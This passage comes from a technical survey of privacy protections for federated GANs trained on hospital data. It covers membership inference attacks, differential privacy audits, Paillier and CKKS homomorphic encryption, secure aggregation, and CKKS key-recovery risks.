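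The experiment is therefore the only real evidence that private GANs leak less. The generator's indirect contact with the data cannot explain the result, because the attack used the discriminator, which trains directly on the real images.

### Why an attack can fail where the guarantee allows it

At ε = 10 the formal limit on the advantage is over 0.99, but the measured advantage was 0.01. Part of the difference could be that the limit is loose for most people. It is calculated for someone whose gradient reaches the clipping limit $C$ at every step, and for an attacker who knows everyone else's record. In the earlier example, a hospital uses all its records for 100 steps with a noise multiplier of 10. The best possible attack would have an advantage of 0.38 against a patient whose gradient always has length $C$ and 0.04 against one whose gradient is always a tenth as long, though the hospital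 would report the same ε for both patients.

The other possibility is that the attack is weak and a better one would succeed. The AUC would be low in either case, so only stronger attacks, or tests on the people likely to be most exposed, can help show which is true.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on what share of the candidates it is tried on are members. Tests usually make half of them members. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022), in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, simulated attacks on four health and survey populations, with CTGAN as one of the generators. They found that a test gives a real attacker's success rate only if the share of members among its candidates equals the share of the population in the training data.

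When the attack on the diffusion model at ε = 1 is tested on a group in which half the people are members, 58% of those it flags are members. If the hospitals' 10,000 patients came from a population of 100,000 similar patients, the same attack would flag 3,600 members and 23,400 non-members, so only 13% of the people flagged would be members. The low proportion of members in the population does not protect someone the attacker already suspects of being a member, and it does not help against an attack with almost no false positives.

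### Whether unique records are more exposed

In their study of tabular data, Pêra and colleagues looked directly for the most exposed people. They ran six attacks on six types of classifier for nine tables, and they also trained three of those types with federated learning among three participants. None of the models used differential privacy. The attacker was an outsider who could query only the finished model, and most attacks on the federated classifiers did little better than guessing.

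For one type of classifier, XGBoost, federated training made the attacks less successful but also made some of the classifiers far less accurate. On a table of shopping histories, accuracy on new records fell from 84% to 31%. A model that has learned little from its training data also leaks little about it, so its resistance to attack is not much of an achievement. Federated neural networks kept their accuracy much better, reaching 92% on the same table.

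Averages again understated the risk. On a table of Covid patients, one of the likelihood-ratio attacks had an average AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, but found 5.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The result varied so much between types of classifier that it may come from only one or two of them.

The high success rates against people with unique records all come from centrally trained XGBoost classifiers. They mean little without a false positive rate, because almost everyone was unique in two of the three tables. In the Covid table, a record counted as unique if no other had the same age, gender, number of days in hospital and date of first positive test. From the sizes Pêra and colleagues give, the test included about 334 members, and 330 of them were unique. An attack that flagged 99.7% of these unique members may have flagged nearly everyone, whether or not they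 were members. In a table about lifestyles, about 94% of the tested members were unique.

Only the third table, about students, separates unique people from the rest, and the attacks identified between five and all eight of them. Unique patients may well be more exposed, as DOMIAS results on a small group of heart-failure patients suggest, but this study doesn't establish that.

### The NIST genomics exercise

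Researchers who test their own defence may choose an attack that happens to be weak against it. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoided this by inviting outside teams to attack federated classifiers that it had set up. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the exercise from the perspective of the team that scored highest overall on membership inference.

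Four clients trained classifiers to predict the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker was a server colluding with one of the clients. It could query every client's model, and it had the colluding client's records and some records that no client had used. It had to assign each of 73 other records to the client that had used it, or to none. Random assignment would get about 26% right.

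Bertoli's attack first trains seven simple models to estimate a record's membership from the classifier's outputs. A final model combines the seven estimates with the classifier's loss on that record. The attacker trains this final model on data from the colluding client, where the attacker knows which records are members.

| Privacy setting | Bertoli's attack | Best rival attack |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53% (39 of 73) | 30% (22) |
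| ε = 200 | 38% (28) | 29% (21) |
| ε = 10 | 25% (18) | 27% (20) |

An ε of 200 gives no practical privacy guarantee, but it still made the attack much less successful. Some of the drop may have other causes, since the models with noise also used a different optimiser and type of normalisation. At ε = 10, no team did noticeably better than random assignment.

Bertoli also compared two attacks using one client with 13 members and 103 non-members, allowing at most one false positive. Without noise, a simple attack based on the loss found 12 of the 13 members, and the combined attack found six. At ε = 200, the simple attack found none and the combined attack found four. Neither found any at ε = 10. A tester using only the simple attack would have concluded that ε = 200 stopped all leakage at this false positive rate.

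The four members found at ε = 200 are weaker evidence of leakage than they seem. As Bertoli describes the method, all 13 members were among 23 records that the seven first-stage models had already trained on as presumed members. If the combined attack could recognise only those 23 records and ranked them at random, it would still find at least four members with at most one false alarm about a quarter of the time. The 73 records in the main test don't have this problem, and the attack got 28 of them right at ε = 200, when guessing would get about 19, which suggests that some leakage remained.

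The noise made the classifier much less accurate. Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of federated training, in which the classifier reached about 93% accuracy without noise and 80% to 85% at ε = 200. At ε = 10, accuracy was between 16% and 47%, depending on how long each client trained per round, compared with about 25% for guessing. The attacks in the exercise targeted other models, which had trained for 100 passes through the data and probably overfitted badly. Even so, a realistically trained classifier learned very little at the only setting that stopped every attack.

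The adaptive GAN for digits worked much better at ε = 10. It had thousands of images with 784 pixels each, while the soybean clients had few plants and a huge number of attributes. The hospitals' table, with 10,000 patients and perhaps 50 columns, is closer to the digits, but the noise would reduce data quality more if a hospital added enough to protect its own 1,000 patients.

### What noise does to synthetic tables

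Tabular data is harder to generate privately than digits, judging by the results in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Tabular Generative Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024). They trained generators centrally on four datasets, with and without noise, and ran five membership attacks on each. The next table compares CTGAN, a GAN for tabular data, with TabDDPM, a diffusion model. Each cell gives the value without noise, then with noise.

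The attack score is the score of the most successful attack, from 0 (no better than guessing) to 100 (always right). To measure usefulness, Zhu and colleagues trained models on the synthetic data to predict each column from the others, then tested them on real data. A usefulness score of 100 means these models did as well as models trained on real data.

| Real data | Rows | CTGAN: attack | CTGAN: usefulness | TabDDPM: attack | TabDDPM: usefulness |
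|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 5,000 | 3 → 3 | 93 → 54 | 46 → 10 | 97 → 55 |
| Housing | 20,640 | 20 → 9 | 64 → 21 | 89 → 4 | 93 → 8 |
| Incomes | 48,842 | 10 → 9 | 83 → 49 | 94 → 6 | 98 → 48 |
| Heart disease | 70,000 | 11 → 14 | 97 → 51 | 94 → 0 | 100 → 71 |

The noise removed a severe membership inference risk from the diffusion model, but it prevented little leakage that these attacks could detect in the GAN and roughly halved the usefulness of the GAN's data. A classifier could also tell the noisy GAN's rows from real ones almost perfectly. It is still unknown whether extra discriminator steps would restore the quality of a table GAN's data, as they did for the digits.

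CTGAN's attack scores, with or without noise, may be due to chance alone. Nearly all the scores without noise are multiples of about 2.86, which is what a test with 70 yes-or-no answers would produce. With so few answers, a random guesser would typically be off by 12 points, and the best of five independent guessers would average about 14. TabDDPM's scores of 89 and 94 are far too high to be due to chance.

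Attacks on TabDDPM varied widely in success. On the income data, an attack that trained shadow generators and compared how often each value occurred scored 94. Another, which counted the attributes that differed between a person's record and the nearest synthetic row, scored 49, and two others scored 0. The attackers in the Synth-MIA benchmark, who knew nothing about the generator, learned little from the same kind of model. The benchmark's low figures for GANs might therefore understate what a better-informed attacker could do, although Zhu and colleagues' shadow attacks revealed little from CTGAN's tables.

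Noise did not reduce every privacy risk. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use the synthetic table to find a combination of attributes that fits exactly one real person. On the income data, the score for this attack rose from 20 to 28 when noise was added to CTGAN. This may be because a poor generator produces many odd rows, some of which happen to match unusual people.

### When the stated guarantee is wrong

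All these comparisons assume that training provides the stated privacy guarantee. Zhu and colleagues' own generator, DP-TLDM, shows how this assumption can fail. They train an autoencoder with privacy noise, use it to compress the real records, and then train a diffusion model on the compressed records without noise. They treat this second stage as post-processing, but it uses the real data again, because each compressed record comes from one real person's record. The autoencoder's guarantee therefore does not extend to the synthetic table.

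DP-TLDM produced much better data than the other two generators with noise. On the heart-disease table, for example, it scored 91 for usefulness. Some of that lead may come from adding no noise in its second stage. Its attack scores were between 6 and 15, so the attacks did not reveal that the privacy guarantee was missing.

The amount of noise is also doubtful. Zhu and colleagues state a privacy level that corresponds to a Gaussian curve with μ = 0.36, which is stricter than ε = 1.39 at δ = 0.0001 and would limit the membership advantage to 0.14. But for three of the four tables they give a noise multiplier of only 0.2. With that value, their own formula gives a μ above 5 even for a single training step with a batch of one record. The stated privacy level therefore doesn't follow from the formula, which affects all three generators with noise.

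An audit can expose such errors by using the formal limit in reverse. If an attack achieves a certain true positive rate and false positive rate, then the real ε must be at least

$$\varepsilon \ge \log\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If an auditor attacks a generator with a stated ε of 1 and finds 30% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, the real ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, so the implementation or its accounting must contain a mistake. The auditor needs enough members and non-members to rule out luck, and must choose the attack before seeing how well it does.

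In the Synth-MIA benchmark, PATE-GAN had a stated ε of 1, which limits an attack's true positive rate to about 2.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. The best attack averaged 3.8%. The excess could be due to chance, because the best of ten attacks was chosen after the results were known. It justifies a proper audit of the implementation but does not yet prove a fault.

Passing an audit proves much less than failing one. In Sebag and colleagues' test at ε = 1, the attack on the ordinary GAN flagged 5% of members and 3% of non-members, so the real ε is at least about 0.5, ignoring sampling error. This is consistent with the stated value of 1, but also with a much larger one. An auditor can get a more informative result by inserting an artificial record that is as unusual as possible, training many models with and without it, and checking whether an attack can tell the two groups of models apart.

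### A defence without a formal guarantee

Because noise degrades data quality so much, some researchers train the generator to resist attacks instead. Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *privGAN*, divide the training data at random into several parts and train a separate generator and discriminator on each. An additional network is trained to identify which generator produced each synthetic record. Each generator is trained to produce records that its own discriminator can't tell from real ones and that this network can't trace to it. If one generator memorised patient B, the network could trace near-copies of B to it, because the other generators were trained on data without B. Training therefore pushes each generator to produce only records that the others could also have produced. A setting λ controls how much weight training gives to preventing this tracing relative to producing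 realistic records.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that, on several image datasets, this method protected against the LOGAN attack and the attacks of Hilprecht and colleagues. Classifiers trained on the synthetic images did almost as well as those trained on images from an ordinary GAN. They also prove that the extra network limits how much the generators can differ from one another, and that with unlimited data the method would give the same result as an ordinary GAN.

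None of this yields an ε, so the protection is known only for attacks that have been tested. The method could give each of the three hospitals its own generator, but it assumes that the parts are random samples of the same data. If the third hospital specialises in young people, the extra network could identify its generator from the patients' ages, and training would then suppress a real difference between the hospitals along with any memorised records.

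## Encrypting model updates so that the server can only add them

In federated averaging, homomorphic encryption lets the server add up the clients' updates without reading them. Encryption leaves the trained GAN almost unchanged, so it avoids the loss of data quality that comes with protecting patients by adding noise, but it requires more computing time and bandwidth. It also stops fewer attackers than noise does, because anyone entitled to see the result can still attack it.

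### One encrypted round

Pejic, Wang and Liang (2022), in *Effect of Homomorphic Encryption on the Performance of Training Federated Learning*, set out the procedure for a federated GAN that averages both networks. For the three hospitals, it goes as follows:

1. Before the first round, a key generator creates a public key, which encrypts, and a secret key, which decrypts. The hospitals get both keys and the server gets only the public one.
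2. Each hospital trains its generator and discriminator on its own patients, then multiplies every parameter by the hospital's weight in the average.
3. Each hospital encrypts the results and uploads them.
4. For each parameter, the server combines the three ciphertexts (encrypted numbers) into one that contains the sum.
5. The hospitals download the encrypted sums, decrypt them and start the next round from the new parameters.

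Encryption does not hide from the server which hospitals took part or how much data they sent. Some versions of the scheme also reveal how many records each hospital has. In *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon, 2026), the server needs these counts because it uses them to weight the encrypted updates.

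This procedure suits designs in which the server only averages the clients' updates. In *MD-GAN*, however, the server trains the generator, which requires reading the clients' feedback.

### Adding numbers with Paillier

Paillier, an older homomorphic scheme, encrypts whole numbers. In the earlier example of federated averaging, the hospitals' weighted values for one parameter were 0.12, 0.15 and 0.01, so the hospitals multiply them by 100 to get 12, 15 and 1.

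The key generator picks two secret prime numbers, here 5 and 7, and publishes their product, $n$ = 35. To encrypt a number $m$, a hospital picks a random number $r$ that has no factor in common with 35 and computes

$$c = (1 + nm)\, r^n \bmod n^2$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division, here by 35² = 1,225.

| Hospital | $m$ | $r$ | $1 + 35m$ | $r^{35} \bmod 1225$ | Ciphertext $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
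| First | 12 | 2 | 421 | 18 | 228 |
| Second | 15 | 3 | 526 | 607 | 782 |
| Third | 1 | 4 | 36 | 324 | 639 |

Without the random number, the same value would always produce the same ciphertext, so the server could encrypt every plausible value with the public key and look for a match.

The server adds the hidden numbers by multiplying the ciphertexts and taking the remainder after division by $n^2 = 1{,}225$. Here, 228 × 782 × 639 leaves a remainder of 19, which is the encrypted sum. Multiplying the ciphertexts adds the hidden numbers because $(1 + 12n)(1 + 15n) = 1 + 27n + 180n^2$, and the last term is a multiple of $n^2$, so it doesn't affect the remainder.

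A hospital decrypts 19 with the secret number 12, the least common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. Raising 19 to the 12th power removes the random numbers and leaves a remainder of 736. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 21. The hospital then multiplies by 3, because 3 × 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. This gives 63, and subtracting 35 leaves 28. Dividing by 100 gives 0.28, exactly the average the hospitals would have got without encryption.

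Anyone can find the factors of 35, so a real key uses a product with more than 600 digits. The sum also has to stay below $n$. With $n = 35$, a total of 40 would decrypt as 5. With a suitable key, a server can add millions of numbers, according to *FPGA Acceleration of Homomorphic Encryption Assisted Federated Learning* by Aboelenien, Alsharkawy and colleagues.

### Packing thousands of parameters with CKKS

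CKKS, which Cheon, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, works on long lists of real numbers at once. In a common setting, it encodes 4,096 parameters as a single polynomial with 8,192 coefficients. Adding two ciphertexts adds all 4,096 pairs of parameters in one operation. The GAN that Pejic and colleagues trained has 6,342,272 parameters, which would fit in 1,549 ciphertexts.

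A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, $c_0$ and $c_1$. Together with the secret key $s$, they satisfy

$$c_0 + c_1 s = \Delta m + e$$

where $m$ contains the packed parameters, $\Delta$ is a large scaling factor and $e$ is a small random noise. The noise is what makes the scheme secure. If it were zero and someone knew $m$, finding $s$ would be simple algebra, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve such equations when each is slightly wrong. (This noise has a different purpose from the noise in differential privacy, and is usually much smaller.)

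The server adds ciphertexts by adding their polynomials, which sums both the parameters and the noise. To decrypt, a hospital computes the left side and divides by $\Delta$, which gives $m + e/\Delta$. The result is approximate because CKKS never removes the noise. Suppose the average is 0.28 and the noise $e$ is 30,000. If $\Delta$ is $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, the result is off by 0.0004. If $\Delta$ is $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, it is off by 0.11, which would ruin most networks.

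Saengtong and colleagues found this pattern in federated classifiers. Accuracy collapsed with a scaling factor of 18 bits, often fell by more than a percentage point with 22 bits, and matched that of unencrypted training with 26 bits or more. The errors can also accumulate. With 22 bits, accuracy on handwritten characters started to decline after 25 rounds. A GAN may need many more rounds than that, so the hospitals should leave some margin when choosing the scaling factor.

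Packing many values into each ciphertext matters because ciphertexts are large. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) packs 120,000 values into 30 ciphertexts totalling 9.8 MB, about 20 times the size of the same values as ordinary 32-bit numbers. *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* (2026) has each device encrypt a single 8-byte number, and the ciphertext is 446 KB with the larger of its two settings.

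### Masks and secret shares

Secure aggregation is the general name for protocols that reveal only a sum, and many of them use masks instead of homomorphic encryption. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number that the server does not know. One of the two adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose the first and second hospitals agree on 37, the first and third on 81, and the second and third on 54, and everyone keeps only the last two digits:

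| Hospital | Value | Calculation | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 + 37 + 81 = 130 | 30 |
| Second | 15 | 15 − 37 + 54 = 32 | 32 |
| Third | 1 | 1 − 81 − 54 = −134 | 66 |

The uploads add up to 128, and the last two digits are the correct sum, 28. Masking takes much less computation than encryption because it needs only additions and random numbers. But if the third hospital loses its connection before uploading, the masks it shares with the others do not cancel. Practical protocols therefore let the remaining clients reconstruct the missing masks.

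Another approach is to split each value into random shares and send each share to a different server. The first hospital could split 12 into 55 and 57, which add up to 112, or 12 when only the last two digits are kept. Each server adds the shares it receives from all the hospitals, and only the two totals together reveal the sum. If the servers combine their shares, however, they can recover each hospital's values.

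With masks, the server can read the combined model, while with homomorphic encryption it sees only ciphertexts. Masks are therefore better if the server has to use the sum, as in DP-FedAvg-GAN, where the server trains the generator. Encryption is better if the hospitals want to hide even the averages from the server.

### What a sum still reveals

Both methods prevent the server from comparing the hospitals' discriminators or gradients. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested a membership attack on single clients' uploads from a federated image classifier. In one setting, 70% of the images the attack flagged were members when the uploads were readable, compared with 50% when masks hid them. This drop is expected because a masked upload looks random. The test did not cover what the attacker could learn from the sum.

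The hospitals still decrypt the combined model in every round, so any of them can attack it as before. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on federated classifiers for discharge records, a client that saw only averages was only slightly less successful at membership inference than a server that saw every update. Encryption also doesn't prevent attacks by the recipient of the generator or synthetic table, because what they receive is the same with or without it.

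A client that detects a record still does not learn which other client held it. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), about a consortium of pharmaceutical companies, limits this protection to the case where every company takes part in every round. If the third hospital skipped a round and patient B's signal weakened, the others could guess where B was treated. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a more systematic attack that combines the sums from many rounds to draw conclusions about one client.

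Even a single sum may hide an update poorly. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, treated the other clients' updates as noise that hides the target client's update, and measured how well it does so. They trained small classifiers with one layer, using between 60 and 90 clients per round, and gave the server only the sum from the first round. The attack has four steps:

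1. Simulate the training of 25,000 clients to learn what updates usually look like.
2. From up to 5,000 simulated updates, choose the two that are easiest to tell apart.
3. Have the target client submit one of these two, and add the other clients' real updates.
4. Subtract each candidate from the sum, and choose the one that leaves the more plausible remainder.

The server could keep both of its error rates down to about 0.5% with a table of incomes and a 210-parameter network. It did even better with handwritten digits and 7,850 parameters. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 hardly helped the target.

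Large networks make the problem worse because each parameter gives the attacker more evidence. Suppose two candidate updates differ in every parameter by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and the noise is independent across parameters. With 100 parameters, the candidates are one standard deviation apart, and the best attack is wrong 31% of the time. With 10,000 parameters, they are ten standard deviations apart, and the attack is almost never wrong. Networks usually have far more parameters than there are other clients whose updates help hide a client's own. The hospitals' GAN could have a million parameters, while each hospital's update is hidden by those of only two others.

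This is strong evidence that summing gives no guarantee like that of differential privacy, but much weaker evidence that someone could tell whether patient B's data was used in training. The attacker had to distinguish two complete updates that it knew exactly and that were chosen to be as different as possible. Adding or removing one of the first hospital's 6,000 patients changes its update far less. The server could try such an attack on the hospitals if they used masks, but with homomorphic encryption only the hospitals could, because only they can read the sum.

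These protections assume an honest-but-curious server. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation and infer information about individual clients' data, no matter how many clients take part.

### Who holds the secret key

In the schemes of Pejic et al. and Saengtong et al., all clients share the same secret key. If the third hospital gives the key to the server, or loses it in a break-in, the server can decrypt every update the other two have uploaded. Saengtong et al. rule this out by assuming that clients are honest, arguing that regulated organisations have little reason to cheat. This argument applies more to deliberate collusion than to theft.

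Threshold encryption avoids the problem because nobody ever has the whole key. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2026), in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, describe how it works with CKKS. Each hospital picks its own secret $s_i$, and the joint key is the sum $s = s_1 + s_2 + s_3$, which no one computes. The hospitals do publish a joint public key, and they all encrypt with it. To decrypt a sum $(c_0, c_1)$, each hospital computes

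$$h_i = c_1 s_i + e_i$$

and shares the result. Adding $c_0$ to the three values of $h_i$ gives the scaled sum plus noise. The extra noise $e_i$ is necessary because without it, anyone who knew $c_1$ could work out $s_i$.

If the server and two of the three hospitals collude, they cannot decrypt the third hospital's upload, but they can work out its update by subtracting their own updates from the decrypted sum. Threshold encryption is therefore most useful when at least two clients are honest. Decryption also fails if any hospital is absent. Some schemes avoid this by letting any $t$ of the clients decrypt, but then $t$ colluding clients can decrypt an individual hospital's upload.

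Joint decryption adds a step to every round. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues timed threshold CKKS for 1.6 million parameters on a laptop processor. With 16 clients, a round took 3.9 seconds of computing, including 2.5 seconds for joint decryption. With 32 clients and higher precision, it took 8 seconds. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, trained classifiers of up to two million parameters with a threshold version of CKKS and reported a computing overhead of 5%.

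Multi-key schemes let each client encrypt with its own key, and the server converts the ciphertexts so that it can add them. *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) found a flaw in CDKS, a multi-key scheme that several applications use. During joint decryption, each client publishes a value that cancels the encryption of its own contribution. The server still has that client's original upload, so it can add the two and read the update. The paper proposes a repaired version.

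### How a published result can reveal a CKKS key

*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that CKKS can lose its protection when someone sees both a ciphertext and its decrypted result. The decrypted result is $\Delta m + e$, the right side of the equation above, with the noise still in it. The observer already has $c_0$ and $c_1$ from the ciphertext, so the equation is exact and the secret key is its only unknown. The observer does not need to know the original data or break the protocol's rules.

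They tested the attack on the main open-source libraries that implement CKKS. It recovered the complete key in almost every setting, and each run took a minute or less. In their example, which resembles the hospitals' case, several hospitals upload encrypted records to a cloud service, and an investigator receives a decrypted statistic. That seemingly harmless statistic could reveal the key to all the records.

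Releasing a generator can create the same situation. If the hospitals publish its parameters straight after the last decryption, the server can match them with the encrypted sums it computed. It could then recover the shared key and decrypt every generator and discriminator it has stored from earlier rounds. Using a new key for the last round would limit the damage to that round's uploads. A synthetic table is much safer to release in this respect because it does not contain the decrypted parameters. Differentially private training does not prevent the attack, because its noise becomes part of $m$ and the equation still holds exactly.

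With threshold CKKS, a hospital could recover the joint key, which none of them is supposed to know, in any round. The hospitals see each decrypted average and may also see the encrypted one. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a similar case, in which a data owner who receives the joint model recovers the key and reads the other owners' data.

The usual countermeasure is to add more noise to the result before anyone sees it, so that the equation becomes inexact again. This noise has to be large, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues follow a guideline that sets its standard deviation at $2^{64}$ times that of the noise it hides. This adds about 64 bits to the numbers in every ciphertext. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues use methods from differential privacy to determine how much noise is needed.

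The amount of noise also depends on how many results the clients decrypt, because an attacker can combine them. *HE-OFT* (2026) calls for half a bit more noise each time the number of decryptions doubles, and replaces the key when the decryption limit is reached. Training a GAN with 1,549 ciphertexts per round for 50 rounds takes about 77,000 decryptions, which would add about 8 bits of noise.

Users cannot assume that their software provides this protection. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), the full protection in the OpenFHE library is an experimental mode that users have to switch on. The settings must also match the exact calculation, because researchers have got around the added noise when the settings were chosen for a different one. Paillier avoids the weakness because it decrypts exactly, so the result contains nothing beyond the sum. Exact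 schemes in the same family as CKKS, such as BFV, are safe only if decryption errors are extremely rare, since attackers can learn about the noise from those errors.

### What encryption costs

Of the researchers cited here, only Pejic and colleagues measured a federated GAN. They split CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, among three clients and trained for 50 rounds, which took 16 hours without encryption. They could not run the encrypted versions, partly because their communication software could not transmit the keys and ciphertexts. Instead, they estimated the encryption and decryption time by timing single operations and multiplying by the number of parameters (or arrays), clients and rounds.

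| Method | Estimated extra time |
|---|---|
| Paillier, 64-bit key | 32 hours |
| Paillier, 128-bit key | 180 hours |
| Paillier, 256-bit key | 507 hours |
| Paillier, 512-bit key | 1,834 hours |
| CKKS, one parameter at a time | 1,347 hours |
| CKKS, whole arrays of parameters | 36 minutes |
| Secret sharing | 55 seconds |

Packing reduces the estimate for CKKS from eight weeks to 36 minutes. Even this may be too high, because it is the sum of the three clients' times. Real clients would work in parallel, which would reduce the estimate to 12 minutes, or just over 1% of the training time. But the estimates exclude the time to transmit the larger ciphertexts, and Pejic and colleagues did not measure whether CKKS made the images worse.

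The Paillier estimates are misleading in the other direction, since none of these keys is secure. Pejic and colleagues compare the 128-bit Paillier key with CKKS at 128-bit security, but a computer can factor a 128-bit number almost immediately. Secure Paillier keys have at least 2,048 bits. Doubling the key from 256 to 512 bits made the estimate 3.6 times as long. At that rate, a 2,048-bit key would take about 24,000 hours, or nearly three years. Packing about 60 parameters into each 2,048-bit number could reduce this to about 400 hours.

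The additions can be slow too. Aboelenien and colleagues averaged three classifiers using a single Paillier adder built in hardware, which took 1.476 milliseconds per parameter, compared with 0.012 milliseconds without encryption. At that speed, the server would need 2.6 hours per round for Pejic's GAN, although it could shorten this by running many adders at once.

Newer measurements support the lower estimate for CKKS. Saengtong and colleagues trained a character classifier with 6.6 million parameters, about the size of that GAN, on three clients. Each client took 6.6 seconds per round to encrypt and 0.9 to decrypt, which adds up to about six minutes over 50 rounds, half the 12 minutes that Pejic's estimate implies. Each client sent and received between 257 and 468 MB per round, compared with about 53 MB for unencrypted 32-bit numbers.

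How much this overhead matters depends mostly on how long the clients train between uploads. In Saengtong and colleagues' test, training took only 1.3 seconds per round, so CKKS accounted for 82% of the client's time. In *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026), training took 3.3 seconds and the network had only 72,000 parameters. Encryption, larger messages and digital signatures together added 6.4%. Pejic's GAN trained for about 19 minutes per round, so a few seconds of encryption are negligible.

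At Saengtong and colleagues' rates, a hospital GAN with a million parameters would need about 1.1 seconds of encryption and decryption per round and between 39 and 71 MB of traffic per hospital. Over 1,000 rounds, that is 19 minutes and at least 39 GB. Bandwidth is therefore likely to be the larger burden, and the hospitals can reduce the overhead most by averaging less often or by sharing only the generator.

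Other ways to reduce the overhead of encryption shift work to the server or weaken the protection. In *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025), clients use an ordinary cipher, which takes 0.008 seconds, and the server converts the result into homomorphic ciphertexts. This keeps each upload to about 1 MB, but the conversion takes the server 40 seconds per client. In *Integrating Homomorphic Encryption and Synthetic Data in FL*, Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller (2025) alternate encrypted rounds on real data with unencrypted rounds on synthetic data. This cut encryption overhead by up to 48% compared with encrypting only part of each update. However, the server can read the unencrypted updates, which may expose anything the synthetic data reveal about patients.

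## Using encryption and noise together

Encryption and noise stop different attackers, so a federated GAN can use both. The table below assumes that the hospitals average both the generator and the discriminator, that each hospital adds enough noise during its own training to protect its patients, and that all three hospitals hold the same CKKS key.

| Attacker | No defence | Noise only | Encryption only | Both |
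|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Can attack each hospital's networks | ε limits the attack | Sees only ciphertexts | Sees only ciphertexts |
| Another client | Can attack the averaged networks | ε limits the attack | Can attack the averaged networks | ε limits the attack |
| Recipient | Can attack the generator or table | ε limits the attack | Can attack the generator or table | ε limits the attack |
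| Server colluding with a client | Can attack each hospital's networks | ε limits the attack | Can attack each hospital's networks | ε limits the attack |

Noise works equally well against all four attackers because the hospital adds it before sharing anything. Everything they see or pool comes from discriminators that are already differentially private. The limit on what they can learn can still be weak, as it is at ε = 8.49.

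Encryption alone protects only against the server. Ghavamipour and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect against curious clients, who decrypt every average. It also does not protect against the recipient of the generator or table, because encryption does not change either one. A server that colludes with one hospital gets the shared key and can read every upload. With threshold encryption, the server and that hospital could work out only the combined update of the other two hospitals.

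Adding encryption to noise therefore improves protection only against the server. This matters most when ε is large, because the noise is then weaker and the server would otherwise see each hospital's networks separately in every round.

### PP-FedGAN step by step

Ghavamipour and colleagues built such a system, PP-FedGAN, and knew of no earlier federated GAN that combined CKKS with differential privacy. It works as follows:

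1. A key distribution server creates one pair of CKKS keys. It sends both keys to every client over a private channel, and only the public key to the aggregation server.
2. The aggregation server sends all clients the same initial generator and discriminator.
3. Each client trains the discriminator on its own records with DP-SGD, then trains the generator for the same number of steps without noise.
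4. The client encrypts each layer of both networks and uploads the ciphertexts.
5. The server collects the uploads in a buffer. Once it has a set number of them, it averages them without waiting for the remaining clients, and sends out the encrypted result.
6. The clients decrypt the average and start the next round from it.

The buffer keeps a slow hospital from holding up the others, but it can make the average more revealing. If the server averages as soon as two of the three hospitals have uploaded, either of those two can subtract its own networks from the average and recover the other's exactly. The other hospital's patients are then protected only by the noise.

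The server also weights every upload equally, so each patient at a hospital with 1,000 patients has about six times as much influence on the shared networks as a patient at a hospital with 6,000.

### The two security theorems

The first theorem concerns the server and shows that PP-FedGAN is IND-CPA secure. This means that someone who chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them can do no better than guess which it is. The proof assumes that the mathematical problem behind CKKS is hard to solve and that the server never obtains the secret key, so neither the key distribution server nor any client may collude with it.

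IND-CPA security does not cover an attacker who also sees decrypted results, so the first theorem does not rule out Li and Micciancio's key-recovery attack if the hospitals publish the generator's parameters.

Under the second theorem, which covers curious clients, PP-FedGAN satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for each record if the noise multiplier and clipping limit are suitable. The proof uses Rényi accounting to total the privacy loss over the discriminator's steps, and post-processing to extend the guarantee to the generator. However, δ covers only the rare exceptions to the limit that ε sets, so the proof's conclusion that δ bounds the probability of leaking any client's information is wrong.

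In another respect, the second theorem is stronger than its wording suggests. The clients add the noise themselves, so the guarantee holds even against a server that has the key.

### Time, message size and image quality

Ghavamipour and colleagues timed PP-FedGAN with four clients that shared one graphics processor. All times are in seconds.

| Version | Client, per round | Server, per round | Ten rounds |
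|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26 | – | 261 |
| Encryption | 36 | 115 | 1,531 |
| Noise | 78 | – | 784 |
| Both | 89 | 115 | 2,096 |

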